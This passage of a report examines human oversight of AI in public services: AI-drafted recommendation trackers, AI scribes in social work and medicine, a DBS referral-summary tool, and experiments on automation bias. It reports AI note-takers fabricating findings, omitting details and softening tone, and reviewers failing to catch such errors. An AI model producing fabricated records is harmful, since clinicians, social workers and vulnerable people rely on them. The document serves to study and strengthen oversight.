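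A small sample is enough to check whether a tracker has this problem. If a quarter of the recommendations marked "implemented" are only partly implemented or worse, someone who checks ten of them at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). By comparison, a reader looking for the rare missed recommendations in radiology reports might need to open a thousand reports. Checking a tracker entry takes more work than checking a radiology report, however. The audit of NIAA and Indigenous Business Australia cost about A$450,000 for 25 recommendations, or A$18,000 each, although that also paid for a review of how both bodies manage recommendations.

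### The UN's National Recommendations Tracking Database

The UN human rights office offers governments the National Recommendations Tracking Database, a free web application for following up on UN recommendations. Each country has its own version. According to the Geneva Academy, each version holds all recommendations UN human rights bodies have made to the country, grouped by theme, by the people concerned and by development goal. Officials use it to plan activities, name a lead institution, set indicators, track progress and draft reports to the UN. By December 2023, about 50 states had asked for access, and ten versions were officially in use.

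Artur Iatsevych of the UN human rights office told the Geneva Academy in an interview how Serbia used the database, which is meant for states, to follow up recommendations on economic, social and cultural rights. The ministry in charge assigned each recommendation to an institution, and staff there entered what they had achieved. The ministry could then see where information was missing or more had to be done. This check is useful, but the progress entries came from the institutions responsible for the work.

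Mirković's *AI for Human Rights Monitoring* (2025) describes an AI feature that now suggests follow-up reports based on the data officials enter. Governments have reason to want this. At the end of 2023, 143 states had a total of 483 overdue reports to UN human rights committees, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Implementation of resolution 51/33 on promoting international cooperation to support national mechanisms* (2024).

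Suppose a UN committee tells a country to stop its police from mistreating detainees. The interior ministry records in the tracker that it has trained 500 officers and issued new rules, and the software drafts two paragraphs from this. A reviewer who compares the draft with the ministry's entries will find nothing made up or left out. But neither the draft nor the entries show whether the police have stopped mistreating detainees.

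No evaluation of the database or its AI feature appears to have been published, so it is unclear how often the drafts contain errors or how much officials change them. At a workshop in July 2025, participants tried AI simulations based on the database. Geneva Academy's *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Human Rights Monitoring* (2025) concludes from the event that human rights monitoring "cannot be outsourced to machines". This view is reasonable, but the account includes no measurements to support it. Several governments that use various tracking tools have also told the UN human rights office that the tools need people to support them.

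### What independent sources need to add

Independent sources have to supply what a ministry does not know or would rather leave out. In the police example, an ombudsman who visits police stations may know that officers ignore the new rules. Defence lawyers may know what happens to complaints, and former detainees can describe how the police treated them.

These sources can also help decide what counts as progress. If the only indicator is the number of officers trained, the ministry can show progress without protecting anyone. Serbia told the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that civil society organisations had helped draw up its plans for carrying out recommendations, and that the plans included indicators everyone had agreed on. Agreeing on indicators in advance makes it harder for either side to choose a convenient one later. The OHCHR report also describes Paraguay's tracker, SIMORE Plus,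 where civil society organisations can register and comment on the progress the government reports.

Each government decides whether ombudsmen and civil society organisations get access to the UN database, so a government could leave out its best-informed critics.

Independent sources can be wrong too. A group that helps victims, for example, sees the worst cases and may miss a general improvement. The tracker should therefore keep the government's account and the independent account in separate fields, each with its source and date, and a draft report should include both. If nobody outside the government has commented, the draft should state that, because readers may otherwise take silence for agreement.

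Mirković suggests that AI could compare government reports with civil society and media documents and flag discrepancies. This seems a better use of a language model than drafting from official data alone, though it would still miss abuses that no one has written down. Someone also has to find out which account is right, perhaps by visiting the police station.

Miloon Kothari, a former UN expert on housing, proposed a stricter test at a UN seminar in 2023, arguing that the main measure of a national follow-up body is whether people's rights improve. A government might carry out a recommendation in full and change little because the recommendation was poor. It is worth recording separately whether a recommendation was carried out and whether rights improved, so that a ministry does not look negligent for following a bad recommendation.

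### Who checks a status before publication

In Malaysia, audit responses go through a committee before they appear on the Auditor-General's public dashboard. In a speech reported by The Sun (Malaysia) (2025), the Auditor-General, Wan Suraya Wan Mohd Radzi, said that she chairs this committee and that it makes sure the responses are genuine. She described the dashboard as AI-powered but did not say what the AI does, how the committee tests responses, or how many it has sent back.

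Vetting by an auditor could prevent mistakes like NIAA's if the committee checks whether the action met its purpose and not just whether the documents are real. But an auditor who approves a response may later have to audit the same matter and could be reluctant to find fault with her own decision, so a different team should carry out the later audit.

The UK government publishes its own account of how it has followed up public inquiries, including the Grenfell inquiry. According to the UK Government's *Public Inquiries* (2025), each inquiry has its own dashboard and the formats differ, so anyone adding up "completed" recommendations across inquiries should first check that the word means the same thing in each. Publishing the details lets outsiders catch mistakes. For example, the full entry for Grenfell recommendation 3 shows that the government marked it complete too early. But the total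 at the top of the page includes this error, and readers who look only at the total will miss it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry checks whether public bodies have responded to its recommendations. According to its *Inquiry Recommendations*, each body should normally publish its planned steps and a timetable within six months. The inquiry writes to ask for this response, up to three times if none appears, and publicly announces the third letter. If the body still doesn't respond, the inquiry asks it to explain why and publishes the answer. The UK government and the devolved administrations have also agreed to report progress every May and November, starting in November 2026.

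This puts pressure on a body that stays silent, but much less on one that replies promptly with a weak plan, because the letters stop once a response appears. In the twice-yearly updates, governments will report what they believe they have done, and someone else will still have to check those claims.

Audit offices could use AI for more of this checking, but so far they mostly use it for other work. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (2026) is based on consultations with 15 audit institutions in 14 countries and the European Union. According to Digital Watch's summary of the paper, *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*, 87% of the institutions had at least one AI tool in regular use, though many of the tools were small or still on trial. The institutions use AI to spot unusual payments, predict which bodies are likely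 to get into difficulty, extract data from documents, and draft, summarise or translate text. Some also use it to analyse satellite and drone images.

The uses listed in the summary do not include deciding whether a body has carried out a recommendation. The institutions treat AI as support for auditors, partly because they do not yet consider it reliable or explainable enough. Some of the tools could still help with follow-up. For example, satellite images might show whether a government has built the houses it promised, but not whether they are fit to live in.

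### A procedure for closing a recommendation

These steps follow from the failures above. Grenfell recommendation 60, on evacuation plans for residents who may need help getting out, shows how they would work.

1. **Restate the purpose.** Write one sentence on what should change and for whom. For recommendation 60, it might be "every resident who needs help to escape has a plan that would work in a fire". Then list each condition in the recommendation, and give any extra promise in the government's response its own entry. A duty that recurs every year should stay open, or move to a permanent list of duties that someone checks on a set date.

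2. **Gather evidence that the change works in practice.** For recommendation 60, the law and the toolkit are only the start. Someone should also look at a sample of buildings to see whether residents have plans. Software can collect the documents, match them to the conditions and show which conditions have no evidence.

3. **Ask an independent or affected person.** This could be a fire officer, a tenants' group or the tenant who uses a wheelchair. "What would you do if the alarm went off tonight?" will reveal more than asking whether she agrees that the recommendation is complete. If nobody replies, the record should show whom the ministry asked and when.

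4. **Name who may close it.** The person responsible for the action should not make this decision alone. At Indigenous Business Australia, the chief executive now approves a closure and the audit committee has to endorse it. NIAA's new rules require approval from a senior official and the head of internal audit, while the committee only notes the result. The first arrangement is safer if the committee reads the evidence. Whoever decides should sign and date the record and choose a specific reason, such as "implemented", "replaced by another action" or "no longer accepted". Software may propose a closure but should not be able to enter one.

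5. **Allow reopening.** Anyone with new evidence should be able to submit it, and a named official should have to answer by a set date. A later audit that finds the same weakness should also lead to a review. If fire officers find tower blocks where residents have no plans, recommendation 60 goes back to "in progress". The earlier closure stays visible, with the name of the person who approved it and the evidence they relied on.

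## Checking case records written by AI

Clinicians and social workers often rely on notes from earlier conversations to decide whether a patient still needs a scan or a family still needs help. Case-documentation tools now draft many of these notes from audio recordings, and organisations depend on the person who was in the room to correct the drafts.

### How speech becomes a record

The software first converts the recording into text and labels who is speaking. A language model then summarizes this transcript, usually under the headings of a form. Finally, a social worker or doctor approves the draft and files it as the official record.

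Transcription software may get a word wrong, such as the name of a drug, or attribute words to the wrong speaker. If a mother says she has stopped drinking and the software attributes her words to the father, the record will show the father as the one who stopped. The software can also add things nobody said. Fortune (2024) reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, had invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics" and, when a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", had added that they were Black. Developers said this tended to happen during pauses, background noise or music. Newer models probably do it less, but a summary that matches its transcript can still be wrong if the transcript is wrong.

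The summary can go wrong in more ways than the transcript, because the model has to choose what matters. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, compared his council's tool, Magic Notes, to a Dictaphone and a typist. The comparison fits the transcript but not the summary, because a typist does not decide what to leave out. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *Your AI scribe is doing three things at once*, make a similar point about psychiatry, where these tools combine at least three functions.

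A summary may also change the tone of case notes. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems, compared with men's, when it summarised case notes. A reviewer might accept each summary because nothing in it is plainly false, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them.

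Records written by AI sometimes present an inference as a fact. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial medical note-takers, found notes of telephone consultations that presented the patient's account as findings from a physical examination. For example, a note might say "ankle swollen on examination", which means that a clinician saw the swelling, when the patient had only described it. In one consultation, a clinician suggested a treatment and then explicitly withdrew the suggestion, but two of the products recorded the treatment as given.

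Once someone has filed the note, the next reader usually cannot tell which sentences came from the conversation. That reader may be a court. Courts may also read reports that police officers draft with similar software.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription in social work. Its researchers interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. By then, one tool alone was in use in 85 local authorities.

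Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said they spent half as long on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few could keep normal working hours for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type, and one used the extra time to ask children how their day at school had gone.

They had also seen serious errors. One draft record described symptoms of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that the social worker noticed the passage and removed it before the record reached the council's system. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a campaign group's summary, says that such warnings "have been reported in official records", but the one Bruff described appeared only in a draft.

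Other drafts contained the wrong people's names. One draft described the weather or someone's pets when the social worker needed it to explain that the parents' arguments were distressing their child. Another social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Some people checked these drafts line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes nearly 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In two minutes, a social worker can read about 480 words, roughly the length of the note, so she is checking it against her memory rather than the transcript.

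No participant reported missing errors in their own work, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. Those colleagues may well have been just as confident in their own work.

The social workers accepted full responsibility for the records, and local authorities and suppliers also expected them to find and correct the errors. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that this leaves social workers with risks they cannot always assess, and that employers should set aside some of the saved time for review. It is still unclear who would be held responsible for a wrong decision that resulted from an AI error. Rules also vary, with some councils banning the tools for statutory work and some police forces banning them from joint meetings with social workers and children.

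Interviews can show that errors have happened, how people check for them and what makes checking difficult, but they cannot give an error rate. The social workers could report only the errors they had noticed, and the 39 people interviewed were not a random sample of users. Councils' own evaluations rarely provide an error rate either, because most concentrate on time saved.

Managers' checks may not catch errors in case records written by AI. In Dumfries and Galloway, social workers must edit every note, and managers check that the records are personal to the family and do not look as if AI had written them. This may improve the writing, but a note can sound personal and still be wrong. Some managers will not know that AI was involved. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from summer 2025 in which participants said that council staff were secretly putting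 case notes into ChatGPT.

### Ontario's tests of 20 medical note-takers

Tests in Ontario, Canada, come closer to measuring the quality of AI-written notes, because every product worked from the same recordings. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, was choosing note-writing tools, which doctors often call AI scribes, for a list of approved products. It gave each bidder recordings of two simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The bidders sent back the notes their software wrote, and medical professionals judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

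The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 products that Supply Ontario approved.

| Problem in the notes | Approved products |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one note | 17 of 20 |
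| Missed such details in both notes | 6 of 20 |

The fabrications included referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. One note said "no masses found", although the recording contained nothing about masses. A false statement like this is particularly dangerous because the next doctor may rely on it and not check for masses.

These figures count products, not notes. The 20 products wrote 40 notes in total. Eleven products missed mental health details in one note and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) missed them.

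Two conversations are too few to predict how often the products fail in ordinary use, and these two may have been harder than most. But the bidders also had an advantage because they produced the notes without a live demonstration. They could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, although they had to sign a statement that they had not edited it. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so current versions may well make fewer mistakes.

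Accuracy hardly affected which products Supply Ontario approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. A product needed 371 points for approval, with no minimum for accuracy. A bidder with no points for accuracy, security or bias controls could still have scored 407. On average, the approved products scored 12 of the 20 points for accuracy.

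The Auditor General recommended a higher weight for accuracy and a minimum score. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weight, saying the existing criteria were appropriate as a whole, but agreed to set minimum scores in future. Minimum scores are probably the more useful change, because a bidder that falls below one cannot make up for it with points for something else, such as having an office in Toronto. How much they help depends on where Supply Ontario sets them. The average approved product would have failed a minimum of 15 out of 20 for accuracy.

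According to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing*, the minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, said that doctors still make the final decisions and that the fabrications occurred in testing, not in real use. He also said the tools save doctors about five hours a week. But Supply Ontario approved the products despite the errors, and doctors elsewhere have found similar errors in real use. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), some doctors reported fabricated or misrepresented diagnoses, examination findings and medication advice, though others said their notes needed only minor editing.

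The minister's first point depends on doctors reading the notes carefully. Ontario's guidelines told them to, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore whether future products can require this confirmation.

### How many notes contain an error

*One note in three*, published in August 2026, gives an error rate for three commercial products. The researchers ran the products on the same 142 consultations, a mix of scripted scenarios and recorded appointments in Britain and the United States. Of the 565 notes produced, 31.3% (plus or minus about four percentage points) contained at least one verified error. Many of the errors concerned medication, allergies or the patient's identity.

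AI models first proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to pursue. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained. This strict test probably removed some real errors along with the false alarms. But Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail on the same tasks, so the result would be more convincing if clinicians had checked a sample.

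The 618 findings average about 3.5 per affected note, across roughly 177 notes, although some may be duplicates. A reviewer who finds one error should therefore reread the whole note.

Error counts also depend heavily on the method. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit, but between 54% and 86% in earlier ones. The only earlier study to count affected notes in the same way found omissions in 18% of notes, close to this audit's 15.4%. A buyer comparing two products needs to know what each supplier counted as an error, and whether its rate is a share of notes or a share of errors.

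### Does the time saved include proper review?

The first two randomised trials of AI scribes appeared in November 2025. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX, a rival product, Nabla, or their usual way of working. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time in their notes than the control group, while DAX made no significant difference.

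The UCLA doctors said the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, these were mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild patient safety event. The doctors relied on their impressions, so these reports leave out any error a doctor overlooked. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that the trial was short and covered a single medical centre.

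UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes the other trial, in which 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three successive groups. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that these clinicians spent about 22 minutes less on documentation each day, with no loss of note quality. Across both trials, clinicians saved 7 to 22 minutes a day.

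The time a doctor spends in a note includes any checking they do there, but it doesn't show whether they checked every drug or signed without reading, which saves more time.

The time spent checking notes matters because the saving on each note is small. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 332 doctors whose average time per note fell from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes after they began using the AI scribe Abridge. One extra minute of checking per note would cancel out this saving. The same paper suggests that dealing with occasional inaccuracies may have taken the UCLA doctors a significant amount of time.

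*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that, in simulated primary care appointments, the share of time clinicians spent on documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% with an AI scribe. But the appointments, including time to review and edit the note, were not significantly shorter overall.

A larger, non-randomised comparison followed 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks, as *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports, so some of the saved time may have gone into extra appointments.

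None of these studies shows that doctors would still save time if they checked every note properly. Social workers may be able to check their records and still save time, because those records take longer to write. If a record takes an hour by hand and half an hour with the tool, 15 minutes of careful checking still leaves a saving of 15 minutes. An employer can test this by timing staff as they check a few dozen notes fully against the recordings, then reporting how much time the tool still saves.

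### Reading the summary first at the Disclosure and Barring Service

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides whether to bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults, usually after an employer or another body refers someone to it. Its caseworkers read AI summaries of evidence they have not yet seen, so they can't check the summaries from memory as a social worker can when she checks a note of her own meeting.

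*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length from the transparency record that the DBS published in October 2026 for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. The tool summarises the documents in a referral, with a citation for each point. For referrals that arrive online, the summary appears when a caseworker first opens the case. According to the record, caseworkers must still review the source material, and they make all the decisions.

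One model finds relevant passages, another describes the images, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the summary. Automated checks then test whether the summary follows from those passages and whether it contains anything unsupported. But as Illingworth points out, they do not test whether the tool found the right passages. Suppose a 60-page referral includes a former colleague's statement on page 47, and the search misses it. The summary can still pass both checks, and all its citations can be correct, but the reader would see no sign that the statement exists.

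The social worker might notice such a gap because she remembers what someone said, but the caseworker has no memory of the events and can find it only by reading the file. By then, the caseworker has an idea of what the case is about from the summary, which may affect what they look for.

When the DBS intends to bar someone, it sends them a letter with the evidence and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can point out a false statement. If a caseworker closes a case because the summary left something out, the DBS sends no such letter, and the child or adult at risk may never know there was a referral.

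The DBS tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real cases, but it has not published an accuracy figure. Even if the tool missed nothing important in those 140 cases, it could still miss something important in up to about 2% of all cases. That would be about 26 of the roughly 1,200 cases the team handles each month.

Illingworth sees the summary as a decision that nobody needs to spend time reading the pages, but caseworkers often have enough time to read them. About 16 caseworkers share the 1,200 cases, so each handles three or four a day and has about two hours per case if they do nothing else. It would be safer for the caseworker to read the evidence and write down a provisional view before opening the summary to check for anything she missed. This would save less time, but she would be comparing two independent readings.

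### What carers think of human review

People who need social care have their own reasons for wanting someone to check the record. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England and analysed 1,102 responses. Each carer read about Alex, who has a chronic health condition and becomes tearful while a social worker assesses what help Alex needs. In one version, the social worker typed the notes. In another, AI summarised a recording of the assessment, and the social worker checked and corrected the summary. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

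The table gives the percentage of carers who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| Was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 53 | 27 | −17 |
| Respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 53 | 15 | −3 |
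| Gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |

On six of the nine questions, the carers rated the checked AI summary about as highly as typed notes. They rated it lower for privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the information needed.

The experiment measured whether people thought the process was fair, not whether the record was accurate. The carers were not a representative sample, and they were judging an imaginary case. Still, the version they accepted described a proper check with corrections. The two-minute read that some social workers described is less than that, though more than no check at all, so a council that tells people "a social worker checks every record" may be promising a more thorough check than it provides.

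Some carers wanted Alex to receive the summary and be able to correct it. This would give Alex more control and add a reviewer who knows the facts.

### Checking a note step by step

Suppose a social worker spends an hour with Ruth, who is 81 and lives alone, to find out what help she needs. The software drafts this note:

> Ruth fell twice in the kitchen last month. She manages her own tablets. Her daughter visits every day. She refuses morning care.

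The first sentence is right. The other three each contain an error.

| Draft | What the recording contains | Error | Corrected note |
|---|---|---|---|
| She manages her own tablets. | Ruth takes them herself but forgets the evening one two or three times a week. | Omission | Ruth takes her own tablets but forgets the evening one two or three times a week. |
| Her daughter visits every day. | Nobody mentions any visits. | Fabrication | Delete the sentence, and ask Ruth who visits her. |
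| She refuses morning care. | Ruth would like help, but the last carer came at six, when she was asleep. | Change of tone | Ruth would like help in the morning, but not as early as six. |

Each error makes Ruth seem to need or want less help than she does. Together they could lead a manager to give her no help. The social worker can find all three as follows.

1. On the same day, before opening the draft, she writes down the few things that mattered most. Her list reads "falls, forgets evening tablet, carer came too early". She adds anything she saw that the recording could not pick up. It is harder to remember what is missing after reading a draft that looks finished.

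2. She looks for the basis of each sentence in the transcript. A search for "daughter" finds nothing about visits, so she deletes the sentence.

3. She then works in the other direction, from her list and the transcript to the draft, and sees that the forgotten tablets are missing. For a routine visit, she can skim the transcript and search for important subjects. If the record may go to court or affect a child's safety, she should read all of it.

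4. She listens to the recording wherever the draft contains a high-risk fact, because the transcript may be wrong too. These facts include names, drugs, doses, allergies, self-harm, violence, and who said or did what. She also checks statements that something is absent, such as "no thoughts of suicide". Extra listening is worthwhile if the speaker has a strong accent or a speech impediment, since some tools make more mistakes with such speech.

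5. She looks for words that judge the person, such as "refuses", and replaces them with what the person said. She also makes clear whether each important statement is something Ruth said, something she saw herself, or her own conclusion.

6. She reads the note to Ruth or sends her a copy, and asks what is wrong or missing. Ruth would know at once that her daughter does not visit every day. If they disagree about something, the record should include both accounts. The social worker should not share a passage that could put someone in danger, such as what a child has said about a parent.

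The draft should stay out of the case system, where others might copy it or act on it, until the social worker has finished the first five steps. Ruth may need a few days to respond, so the software should keep the recording for at least that long. The social worker should deal with any urgent danger before following these steps. If Ruth had said she had taken too many tablets that morning, the social worker would get medical help first and correct the note afterwards.

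If Ruth finds a mistake after the note has gone into the file, the social worker should correct it there and send the new version to everyone who received the old one.

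## Setting up human review that catches errors, and testing it

The social worker who corrected Ruth's note had the recording, knew what to look for, had time to check, and could delete a false sentence without asking anyone. Many reviewers lack at least one of these. Even those with all four miss errors, so an organisation also needs to measure how many they catch.

### What a reviewer needs

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories, using data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person got. Advisers were allowed to override it but could rarely do so, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions. They had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance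 on when to override. The screens made it hard to see whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

A reviewer needs access to the source record, because without it she can judge only whether an output sounds plausible. For example, an adviser who sees a category but not the work history behind it cannot tell whether the software has left out a job.

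The reviewer also needs to know the subject and how the software tends to fail. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a score that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly had too little training to know how much weight to give it. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's mistakes, and cites research in which people who encountered failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards.

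Time is often the scarcest of these conditions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how OpenAI's o4-mini had marked two sets of 41 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark wrongly, or to concentrate on borderline marks.

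A reviewer's disagreement must also have an effect. In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree with the system without being penalized or given extra work. The EDPS describes field experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Those who received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias were no more inclined to follow them than those who received recommendations from an AI that was not. The professionals tended to put their company's interests first. Small amounts of extra work can also discourage disagreement. If a reviewer has to write a paragraph each time she rejects an output but can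 accept one with a click, accepting is the easier way to finish the queue. A manager can even this out by asking for a short reason for some acceptances.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Experienced specialists are also prone to automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

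| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The product was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the figures do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes with a real one.

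Choosing reviewers who are sceptical of AI may not stop them from accepting its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study from July 2026, an AI wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians then gave those patients more doses, whatever their attitude to AI and however reliable they thought it was. The source of the advice may not matter much. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice whether they thought it came from an AI or from a colleague.

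The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took extra work. The effort of correcting seems to matter, and designers can easily reduce it by making it as quick to reject an output as to accept it.

AI advice can still help people make better decisions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, physicians with an AI assistant more often had the right diagnosis among their top three. Some appeared to adopt its wrong suggestions, but the difference from the comparison group was not statistically significant.

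### The experiment with 48 physicians

In most of these experiments, the AI's error rate is fixed, but Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, npj Digital Medicine, 13 November 2026). Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors.

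Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that 90% were correct in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

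The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three they did better than the AI, so they were rejecting some of its mistakes, but they did worse than people who had not yet seen its recommendation. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

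Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before getting advice. The researchers expected it to help, but the two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap could be chance, because each group had only 24 people and individuals varied widely. The result is therefore better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

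The participants' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Having heard that the AI was 96% accurate, they seem to have taken its disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes and changed right answers to wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues present this explanation as tentative.

A real fault might be less sudden and harder to spot, or it might be easier to spot for a doctor who can examine the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined a failing AI with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which did more damage. Recruitment ran from October 2023 to May 2024, but the study's age matters less than it would in a test of a model, because the AI's errors were artificial and the experiment measured how people respond to them.

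### When it helps to judge first

Earlier studies were more encouraging. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes them as showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. One source for this is a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Schlicker and colleagues also cite as a basis for their own design.

The child protection teams in Douglas County also made their own judgments before seeing the risk scores, and the scores changed only two of their decisions. So judging first can lead reviewers to disregard good scores as well as bad ones.

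The results most likely differ because evidence can settle some disagreements but not others. A caseworker who thought a score was too high could explain that the child was now staying with a different adult. A physician who heard a normal heartbeat when the AI's answer was "abnormal" could only play the recording again. This fits research showing that AI explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise.

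The way the AI was described probably mattered too. The physicians had a figure of 96% in mind, while caseworkers in Douglas County were often unsure what a score meant. An organisation should be careful about telling reviewers how accurate its software is, especially if the figure comes from the supplier's tests rather than the organisation's own records.

The physicians could also overwrite their first answers, which were more accurate. Software could instead keep the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the AI to a second person, who sees both answers without knowing which came from the AI. The experiment did not test this, but the design would use judgements that stayed accurate when the AI failed.

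In tracking and casework, having reviewers judge before they see the software's proposal seems most useful where they can cite a passage. An official who has written "not complete, no law yet" for Grenfell recommendation 60 has a fact to set against the software's proposed "complete". It is less useful for judgements of tone or degree, where the official may defer to the software.

### Ben Green's objection

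Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that better procedures can make this kind of oversight work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about poor tools and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

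Ontario's approval of AI note-takers fits the second part of the argument, since the minister answered reports of fabrications by pointing out that doctors make the final decisions. The EDPS gives another example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its suppliers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

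Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes the related proposal that American courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards.

Reviewers do catch some errors, so the first part of Green's argument is too strong if it means that they catch none. Staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores that a fault had made wrong. The physicians got 58% of the last block right, when following the AI would have given them 0%. But policymakers who require human oversight usually promise much more than this. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) also reports Green's more ordinary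 concern that reviewers have many cases and tight schedules.

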